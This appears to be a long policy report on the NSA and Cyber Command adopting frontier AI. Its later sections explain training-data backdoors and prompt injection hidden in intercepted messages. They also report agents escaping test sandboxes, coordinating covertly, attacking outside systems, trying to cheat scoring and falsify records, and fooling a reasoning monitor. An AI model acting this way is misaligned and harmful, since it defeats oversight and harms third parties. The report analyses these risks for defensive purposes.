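Kosiba said in August that the NSA has used AI in various forms for decades, so software that sorts intercepted communications is not new to the agency. Older programs generally did one job each, such as recognizing a speaker's voice or searching for a phrase. A single frontier model can translate a conversation, summarize it and answer an analyst's questions about it. The NSA's 2024 trial of generative AI covered intelligence work, but the agency has not said whether it put intercepts into the models.

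Mistakes in this work can be hard to spot. If a model drops the word "not" from a translated message about a missile test, the summary will still read well. Analysts can guard against such errors by having the model link each statement to the original message, and by listening to the recording before they report anything important. This checking takes time, so the models would probably help most with the huge volume of material that nobody reads now.

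Cyber Command has asked for money to use AI in planning, but has not shown that it does so. A planner who wanted to disable an enemy's air defense radar might ask a model which computers the radar depends on, how operators could reach them, and what else would fail if the operators shut them down. A person would still choose the plan, but from options the model had selected.

The command has a practical reason to want this help. Rudd told the Senate that it carried out more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, and expected even more in 2026. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Sutton told a conference in September that "demand far exceeds the supply" of cyber operations. If planning limits the number of operations, AI could increase that number without the years it takes to train more people.

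The nearest public example is the Pentagon's Maven system, which is outside Cyber Command. Maven helps analyze intelligence and has suggested targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. It used Anthropic's tools until the ban. The military has therefore been willing to use commercial AI in a system that helps choose targets, even when mistakes could kill people. This makes cyber planning a plausible use, but it isn't evidence that Cyber Command has started using AI for it.

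### Reporting a zero-day or keeping it

Suppose Mythos finds an unknown flaw in a firewall that both the Pentagon and the Chinese military use. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer can fix it, but the Chinese military will eventually install the fix too. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, it has a way into Chinese networks, but every American hospital with the same firewall remains exposed. The agency can quietly add some protection to the Pentagon's firewalls, but it can't warn the hospitals without risking the secret.

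The NSA has made the wrong choice here before. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and used an exploit for it called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

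The government makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its name refers to the competing interests, or "equities", of different agencies. The White House published the rules in a charter in November 2017, and later administrations may have changed some details. The charter sets out these steps:

1. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The NSA runs the office that receives these submissions.
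2. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. They include the departments of Homeland Security and Commerce as well as the CIA and the Pentagon.
3. If they disagree, their experts try to reach a consensus. If that fails, a board of agency representatives votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the agency should tell the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

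The agencies weigh how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or military operations. Some flaws never reach the board, for example when an agreement with a foreign partner requires secrecy. The process also excludes simple setup mistakes like the forgotten administrator account.

A model like Mythos could overwhelm this system. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process, without revealing how many it kept. IAPS reports that AI-discovered vulnerabilities numbered in single or double digits through most of 2025. By May 2026 Anthropic alone had reported almost 1,600 to open-source developers. If the NSA used Mythos on a similar scale, officials from a dozen or so agencies could not study every flaw in a few days. They might have to decide by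 category, for example by disclosing any flaw in software that American hospitals or power companies use.

Better models also weaken the case for keeping a flaw secret, because the NSA gains most from flaws that nobody else is likely to discover. If it found a flaw by using a commercial model to search a popular program, anyone with a comparable model could find it too, including foreign intelligence services as their models improve. The flaw could also lose its value quickly, because the developer might use the same model to find and fix it.

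An intelligence officer could draw the opposite conclusion, because the NSA needs more flaws to maintain its access if each one doesn't last as long. Disclosing a flaw does less harm to that access when the model can find a replacement, but replacements may be scarce in well-protected foreign networks. On balance, the argument for disclosure seems stronger for software that Americans use widely than for a product that only a foreign military uses, where disclosure would protect almost nobody in the United States.

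### The law on military cyber operations

Orders for a military cyber operation run from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the commander. Sutton supervises cyber policy and the readiness of the force, but she does not control operations.

According to Otto, Sutton traces the military's current approach to 2018, when it gained authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity. That year Congress confirmed that the authority covered secret operations, even outside a war. Traditional military activities are exempt from the rules for covert action by intelligence agencies, which require the president to approve the action in writing and inform Congress's intelligence committees. For a sensitive military cyber operation, the Pentagon instead has to notify the armed services committees within 48 hours afterward. The NSA's spying falls under separate authorities.

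In an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict also applies, and it requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. An attack is unlawful if commanders expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The law makes no exception for AI, and commanders remain responsible when they use a model.

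Attacks on the power supply show how hard these judgments can be. President Trump and others have linked power outages during the Venezuela operation to a cyberattack, though experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain them. A blackout that disables an air defense system can also stop a dialysis machine, so planners have to estimate which civilians depend on the same power line and for how long. A model might trace these connections faster than people could, but it might also miss one.

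Much of Cyber Command's activity takes place outside armed conflict, or does too little damage to count as an attack, so the detailed rules on attacks may not apply to it. Pentagon policy still requires the military to follow the basic principles of the law of war in operations outside armed conflict.

The military also reviews whether its weapons are lawful before it uses them. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an Air Force document that requires this review for cyber weapons, which the document defines as devices or software meant to disrupt, degrade or destroy an opponent's systems or data. A program that only copies files would probably not meet that definition. A model that can write both kinds of program is harder to classify, because its legal status would depend on what someone asked it to produce.

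### Surveillance law

The NSA generally needs a court order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to target an American, or anyone inside the United States. Section 702 of the act, which Congress has to keep renewing, was written to let the agency collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate order for each person. Executive Order 12333 governs much of its other collection abroad. All of this collection can pick up messages to or from Americans, so the NSA has to follow rules on how long it keeps them, who can see them and when analysts can search for an American by name.

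These rules would apply to a model's searches too. An agent investigating a foreign hacker might look up 200 employees of an American company that the hacker had attacked. An analyst would need a proper foreign intelligence reason to search for those names, and handing the job to an agent shouldn't remove that requirement. The search system could block such requests until a person approved them, or the NSA could review them afterward. Blocking would protect privacy better but slow the agent down.

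The White House memorandum of June 2026 bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum, whose accompanying framework listed forbidden AI uses and others that needed extra checks. The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, along with a classified annex.

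The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The criticism has some merit, because a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what was already illegal, and the memorandum creates no right that a person could enforce in court.

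The harder cases involve lawful uses. In a letter published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying commercial records of internet connections, including some entirely within the United States. An agency can learn only so much from such records when people have to read them, but a model could combine millions of them into detailed profiles without anyone collecting new records. Anthropic wanted a contractual ban on domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon's refusal was one cause of their dispute. The memorandum does not settle whether the NSA should do everything with AI that current law allows.

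### The directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also review some of these weapons before the military develops or uses them. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An agent that broke into networks on its own would therefore not need this review.

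It is unclear whether the directive still excludes cyber tools. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update.

The exclusion makes practical sense because defensive software already blocks malicious traffic automatically, many times a second, and nobody wants a senior official to review every new filter. But it also covers an agent that could shut down a power station. A narrower exception could cover tools that only defend the military's own networks, and keep tools that can damage someone else's systems under the directive.

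Even the directive's supporters would have trouble with its vocabulary. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people confuse it with newer terms such as "agentic warfare".

Cyber weapons have their own testing rules. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction that took effect in July, requires testing before the military uses a cyber weapon or a tool that supports one. The tests should give commanders measurable confidence that the weapon or tool works as designed. Officials can adjust the testing to its risk and complexity and to the resources available.

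In an emergency, a regional commander acting under his own authority can skip some, but not all, of the tests. If he is acting under Cyber Command's authority, he has to ask its commander, Rudd. The instruction does not cover the NSA's signals intelligence tools, which the agency tests under its own authority. So the same exploit might undergo different tests depending on which of Rudd's two organizations used it.

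Testing works best when a tool stays the same. A conventional cyber weapon is a finished program, so testers can run it on a copy of the target's network to see what it damages. A model can write a new program for each target, possibly in the middle of an operation. Testing the model shows how it usually behaves, but testers would still have to check each program it writes. One solution is to let the model work freely in a laboratory and put any exploit it produces through the normal tests. That would keep most of the speed gained in finding flaws but lose some of the speed gained in using them.

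### Officials' promises and the pressure to go faster

In April, Brigadier General Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, gave the clearest public assurance about human control. He told Axios that the command was testing different levels of supervision but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". Kosiba made a similar promise for the NSA in August, saying that using the models "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" that the agency was obeying the law.

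The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* distinguishes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it needs no further human involvement. If Novotny was using the terms this way, the promise would still allow Cyber Command to let an agent choose its own targets as long as somebody was watching.

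Human monitoring may not be enough when software acts in seconds. Suppose an agent proposes a new action every 30 seconds and a person needs five minutes to check each one properly. Keeping up with the agent would take ten people, or 30 if three people had to check each action. These numbers are invented, but any agency that bought AI for its speed would face the same problem. It could slow the agent down, hire more checkers or let people approve whole categories of action in advance. The checks could also become careless without anyone intending it, for example on a night shift.

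The case for speed is strongest in defense. If an intruder can spread through a network in half an hour, a model that disconnects an infected computer immediately may save the rest. If the model is wrong, an employee loses a computer for the afternoon, but wrongly disconnecting a server that supports a combat operation would be much worse. The command could therefore let a model take easily reversible actions on its own and require approval for the others. Army Cyber Command does something similar with its own agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that people check the agents' work and that the Army command plans to reduce the restrictions gradually as the agents improve.

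Attacks usually leave more time for human review. Getting into a well-protected foreign network and studying it can take months, so an extra hour for lawyers and commanders makes little difference. Speed matters more once the other side notices the intrusion and starts removing the attackers. But a damaging action taken in a hurry on a foreign network would also be the hardest kind to reverse.

Novotny told Axios that the military's existing rules on civilian targets were enough for AI. Even if the command trained a model to attack a whole country, he said, it would know in advance about the hospitals and schools, and it would test whether the model did what the command said it would. He is right that AI doesn't change what the law protects. A planner can give a model a list of protected networks, and software outside the model can block any attempt to reach them.

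But a list of hospitals doesn't show everything they depend on, so an attack can harm them without targeting them. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread far beyond its targets. It stopped the shipping company Maersk from booking cargo and damaged computer systems at American hospitals. Novotny's promise to test the model is therefore more important than his promise to know where the hospitals are, and the tests would have to include what happens when an attack spreads.

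Kosiba's promise also has limits. People can check whether the NSA had legal authority to collect a message and whether an analyst had a good reason to search for it, but they can't easily check a model's thousands of decisions about which messages to ignore. A person who sees the model give the right answer hundreds of times may also start approving its work without reading it.

Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that the June memorandum gives responsibility for AI to the military chain of command rather than to outside regulators. One advantage is that an officer who approves an operation can't blame a committee or a software company if it goes wrong. But Rudd decides some of the exceptions to the models' testing, and his own organizations want results from those models. Courts and congressional committees can still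 question him, but usually in secret and often after the operation is over.

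## What could go wrong with an AI model on a classified network?

An isolated network prevents a model from sending secrets over the internet and outsiders from reaching it directly. But someone may have tampered with the model before it arrived, and the data it reads may contain hostile instructions. The model may also reveal secrets to users who aren't cleared to see them, make convincing mistakes or, if it is an agent, take actions nobody authorized. Any study of how to deploy models "safely" has to cover all of these risks.

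On 30 April 2026, about a week before Rudd's email, NSA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it had written with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

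Read literally, the guidance rules out most work for agents on a top-secret network. It is only advice, though, and doesn't cover ordinary chatbots. The agencies also recommend starting agents with little access and adding more as people learn their limits. The task force would still have to explain why its agents should have access that the NSA advises everyone else to withhold.

### Tampering before delivery

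Developers train models on large amounts of text, much of it from public websites. An attacker can post pages that, if used in training, give a model a "backdoor", a hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The hash checks that staff run when a model is delivered can't detect a backdoor. Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told a House committee in April that attackers could compromise models at every point in their supply chains, beginning with the training data.

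Attackers may not need much text to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to see whether the models would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

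Gibberish is easy for researchers to measure, but users would notice it at once. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor. The researchers trained small models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which was supposed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

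The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued that command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The smallest model did so for 13.1%. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability. An agency that tested such a model on ordinary work would probably approve it.

This attack would fail on an isolated network because the agent could not reach the attacker's website. But an attacker could choose a command that needs no connection, such as one that deletes files. The trigger would still work if the network's own files contained the right words, because the attacker wouldn't have to send anything to the network. Classification markings would be an obvious trigger for an attacker interested in the US government, since they are everywhere on a top-secret network but probably much rarer in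 a company's tests.

Neither study shows that anyone has done this to a commercial frontier model. Such models are far larger than those in the experiments, and poisoning 0.1% of their training text would take a huge number of web pages. But Hu and colleagues had some success poisoning only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The NSA could reduce the risk by testing models with realistic file names and markings, and by letting agents run only commands from an approved list.

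### Hostile instructions in the data

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of a document for an instruction. Attackers exploit this with "prompt injection". For example, a foreign officer who suspects that the NSA reads his email could add a line telling any AI system to leave the message out of its summaries.

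Isolating the network does little to prevent this, because the NSA itself carries the officer's message onto it. Most organizations can lower the risk by keeping strangers' text away from their models, but the NSA collects its adversaries' communications and can't keep them from the model without giving up one of the main reasons for having it. Isolation does stop the model from sending anything back to the officer over the internet, but he doesn't need a reply if he only wants the NSA to overlook him.

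*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this kind of attack, a three-week competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

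Even the lowest success rate matters to an agency that reads millions of messages. If each hostile message had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an adversary who sent 500 of them would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts aren't independent, and a trick that fails once against a model will often fail again.

The competition was also easier for attackers than a real target would be, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking and how the model responded. A foreign spy would see neither, but could practice on the public version of the same model, since the NSA wants commercial models. Some strategies also worked against several companies' models.

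Other tests give very different rates. In the *LivePI* benchmark, injection by email worked in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, and *LivePI* (2026) concludes that stronger models alone may not solve the problem. In a set of legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the attack success rate ranged from 9.5% for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for one using GPT-5.2. OSS-120B did better than GPT-5.2 partly because it overlooked the planted text, so its lower rate is little reason to trust it with intelligence reports.

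The six agencies recommend filters for suspicious text, but say controls on a model's input only partly reduce the risk. They also suggest giving AI agents separate roles, such as reading and acting. If the agent that reads intercepted messages can't send or delete anything, a hostile message can do less damage. The message could still cause the agent to leave something out, so analysts would have to spot-check what it left out.

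### Secrets reaching the wrong colleagues

Isolating a network from the internet doesn't stop its own users from getting into each other's compartments. If a model's output reveals one analyst's secret source to another who has a security clearance but no access to that compartment, the secret has leaked, even though it stayed on the network.

There seem to be no published tests of how often models leak information between people with different clearances. The closest evidence comes from ordinary office work. In the legal tasks in *DTap*, injected text could make an agent send confidential messages to an unauthorized person, and this worked 88.2% of the time against the most vulnerable agent. The attack works only if the agent obeys the text and has permission to send the message. An agency can deny that permission with conventional software, whatever the model does.

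Organizations often get permissions wrong. The six agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only its user's. A user with few rights can then get the assistant to fetch information he could not open himself. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts. If an analyst lost access to a compartment at noon, an agent she started that morning could continue to search it.

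Permission checks also don't settle who may read what the model writes. Suppose an analyst with access to two compartments asks for a summary of both and saves it in a folder meant for only one team. The model and the search software have worked correctly, but that team can now read secrets from the other compartment. The system could label every answer with the restrictions of all the files used to produce it. That would be safe but inconvenient, because one sentence from a tightly held file could keep a ten-page report from most of the people who need it.

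### Confident mistakes

The six agencies write that language models "quite often make mistakes". Developers train them to produce answers that people rate highly, which is different from training them to notice when they don't know something. If several agents work together, one may invent a fact that the others then treat as established.

Even the best AI models make mistakes in the work they are known for, as Mythos did when it overrated the severity of many flaws. Isolation may make such mistakes harder to correct, because a model without internet access can't check public sources and its developer may never hear about the error.

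Some mistakes come from reading evidence in a biased way. In September, Anthropic analyzed incidents in which its models had reached the real internet during hacking tests that it had told them were simulations. One model investigated at length and concluded, against most of the evidence, that it was using a replica of the entire internet. That conclusion allowed it to continue its task. A model asked to find signs of an attack might similarly see them in harmless troop movements.

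Anthropic also showed pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier work. These copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the copy in the incident. An intelligence agency could likewise give the most important evidence to a fresh copy before an analyst relies on the original copy's conclusion. A different company's model would be a better check because it is less likely to share the first model's weaknesses.

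Checking a model's written reasoning may not be enough. One of Anthropic's automated monitors reads that reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's explanation led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing was real.

### Agents that exceed their orders

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI all disclosed that agents had attacked real systems or people during hacking tests.

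| Who ran the tests | Internet access | What the agents did | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got around the controls | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | They obtained credentials and limited private data, and took control of an OpenAI research cluster |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Models broke into real organizations' systems in four incidents | One model copied and deleted a company's data; another's malicious software ran on 15 outside systems |
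| AISI | Open on purpose | Agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs | The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm |

The OpenAI case was the largest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant to keep most of its agents apart and offline. The agents found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service that supplied them with software, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

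Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and many joined the attack after recognizing that it was outside their task.

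They were wrong about the scoring. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's system would have accepted, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set that none of its models had solved, and some of these were probably impossible.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read the records. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of its safeguards, so the investigation did not verify OpenAI's claims about those safeguards. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, although they looked for ways to falsify the records of their work.

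In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were offline. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and concluded that the models had also been reckless. In later experiments on the most worrying case, Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet.

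In a simulation of that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They seem safer, but Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts their real behavior. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA used Mythos 5, so the agency may have run the model that did worst in this simulation.

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they didn't break out of anything. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model invented several identities to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code, but the developer refused.

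A top-secret network would have kept all of these agents away from outside victims if it was really isolated. Anthropic and its testing partner had both thought their tests were offline, so an agency should confirm the isolation itself and keep checking it. Isolation wouldn't have protected systems inside the network. OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's own research network and passed messages through a service that many of them were allowed to use. On the NSA's network, a similar service could carry secrets between agents working in different compartments.

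### When the model's job is hacking

All three organizations had switched off protections that normally limit hacking, to see what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. Cyber Command and the NSA would also have to switch off some of these protections to use a model for offensive work, because they would block that work.

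It can keep monitoring, however. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring of agents used in cyber defense and a way to stop them. Both seem even more important for agents used in attacks.

A model is also harder to isolate when it's used for hacking. It can study a foreign router's software offline, but an agent that breaks into the real router needs a connection to it. The safest arrangement would be to keep the model on the isolated network and have people carry its finished tools to separate systems, although the model then couldn't adapt to conditions on the target during an operation.

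Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional one in its exercise. Anthropic hadn't told the model which systems it was allowed to attack, and in later experiments, clues that the attack was unauthorized made the model much less likely to continue. This suggests that if an agency connects a military agent to its targets, the agent needs a precise list of permitted targets, not just a list of protected networks.

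A model may also fail to recognize who has the authority to approve an operation. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Military commanders already have rules about who can approve an operation. The system could enforce them by requiring a digital signature from an authorized officer, so that a message from another agent could not serve as an order.

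A model may be most dangerous when its target is difficult. OpenAI's agents took bigger risks as they kept working on tasks they couldn't solve, and a well-defended foreign network may have no way in. An agency should therefore reward a model for reporting failure, but officers who want results may be tempted to tell it to keep trying.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that he was concerned about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos and that their makers had a responsibility to be careful (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). But once an isolated copy like Claude Gov is on a classified network, the company that made it can't watch or stop it, so most of the responsibility belongs to the agency that runs it.

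### The risk of refusing AI

Supporters of faster adoption reply that refusing AI is dangerous too. Sutton told Congress that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already using AI, and that countries that adopt it first will have an advantage over those that follow quickly. She cited a February Google report that attackers were using Gemini at every stage of their operations. In May the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that attackers were using AI to develop attacks faster and launch more of them.

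People make mistakes too, and they can't read everything the NSA collects. If nobody would otherwise look at a set of messages, a model that finds half of the important ones is an improvement, as long as analysts don't assume it found them all. The same reasoning partly answers the concern about prompt injection, because a message that tricks a model into ignoring it leaves the NSA no worse off than if nobody had read it. But this reasoning doesn't justify letting that model send messages or delete files.

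The argument for fast adoption does little to reduce concerns about tampering or leaks. An adversary that has planted a backdoor in a model benefits when the NSA adopts the model quickly and uses it widely. Leaked secrets are also hard to recover, but an agency that waits three months for better access controls can still install the model afterward.

When the risk is that an agent will exceed its orders, the argument is stronger for defense, where mistakes are often easy to undo, than for attacks on foreign networks. An American agent is no less likely to hit the wrong target because another country is willing to use reckless ones, and the United States would have to deal with the consequences.

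## What gives the government access to these models, and what can end it?

Private companies own the frontier models that Cyber Command and the NSA want to use, and decide who can have them and on what terms. The government gets access in several ways, and each can fail for different reasons. In 2026 the Pentagon banned one of its main AI suppliers. Three months later, another part of the government cut off some NSA staff from that supplier's best model.

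| Basis of access | What it provides | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The May 2026 agreements | AI from eight companies on classified networks | Cancellation or a dispute over terms; the contracts are not public |
| The June executive order | Up to 30 days with a new model before other outside partners get it | A developer's decision not to take part |
| Project Glasswing | Mythos for NSA teams that test the government's own defenses | A decision by Anthropic, or government limits on the model |
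| The NSA's exception | "Experimental" use of Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban | A change of mind by the government or Anthropic |
| Open-weight models | A copy that an agency can keep | A government rule against using it |

### The May agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Oracle joined them a few hours later. The agreements cover impact levels 6 and 7, so they should apply to the kind of network the May task force is studying. The War Department says the companies will provide resources to deploy their AI at both levels for "lawful operational use".

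Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that some of the companies sell proprietary models, while others, such as Microsoft and Amazon, provide infrastructure. He also mentioned open-source models, which he called a new effort for the department. Open-source models are the hardest for a supplier to take back.

Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still working out the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much it would pay. The agreements do not appear to be public, so "lawful operational use" could mean any use the law allows, or the agreements could set further conditions. OpenAI's earlier agreement let the company run its own safety checks and did not cover the NSA. The announcement doesn't say whether the new agreement keeps those terms.

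The Pentagon wanted more suppliers because it had depended heavily on one. Claude had been the only AI model allowed on its classified network, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). Michael said it was irresponsible to rely on any single partner. Having eight suppliers makes it easier to replace a chatbot that summarizes reports, particularly if Cyber Command can swap models as it plans to. It helps less when only one or two companies have a model that can do the job, as was true of advanced hacking that May.

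### The June executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary program for new models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

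Agencies including the NSA were to design classified tests and set the threshold for a covered model. The NSA's director, General Rudd, decides which models meet it. He must consult others, including the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, but the order doesn't require their agreement.

Developers don't need permission to release a model, because the order rules out mandatory licensing or approval. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Trump scrapped an earlier draft that required a 90-day review in May, after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others argued that the review would help Chinese competitors.

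The program may be less voluntary than it looks. In August, officials told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers that the government would review new models to make sure they couldn't help build biological weapons or break into classified American systems. By then, the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A developer might reasonably worry about what would happen if it refused, although there is no public evidence that officials threatened anyone.

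The White House also told developers that the program would leave out open-weight models. An executive briefed on the policy told the New York Times that this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The NSA can still download these models once they are public, but it loses the advance warning, which could matter more for open-weight models because developers can't recall them.

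The tests and the program were due by 1 August. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke about them later that month, but Defense One noted that his comments did not show that the program was fully running or that any company had provided a model through it. The order still appeared to be in force in early December.

### The June directive

The presidential memorandum of 5 June tells defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to use a diverse group of suppliers. Agencies had 120 days, until early October, to update their purchasing rules so that their staff would no longer have worse AI than the public. Nothing in the memorandum forces a company to sell to them.

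The memorandum does, however, direct agencies to end contracts and subcontracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, as relayed by Fudan University, links that policy directly to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

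An agency that still needs such a company can make an exception for up to a year, for reasons such as testing or an urgent operation. The head of the agency has to personally report the exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum appeared to still be in force in December, but little public evidence shows whether agencies met its deadlines or how many exceptions they have made.

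### Anthropic's two limits

At first the Pentagon used Claude under a usage policy written for government customers. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's account that in September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

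Pentagon officials described a more difficult negotiation to the New York Times, saying that Anthropic presented 25 pages of restrictions and that it took several contentious months to reduce them to two limits. The accounts are compatible, and both end with the same two limits. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the company would not supply the military without assurances on both, but Hegseth refused to give them.

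In late February and early March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

The Pentagon used two laws. Section 3252 lets it act alone and without warning the company. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but the Pentagon claimed urgency and acted immediately. Lawfare knew of no American company that the government had previously designated under either law.

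### The court cases

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Section 3252 designation was unlawful. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also found that the government had no real basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model.

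The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought they were irrelevant because the law depends on what a supplier does. The majority also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized.

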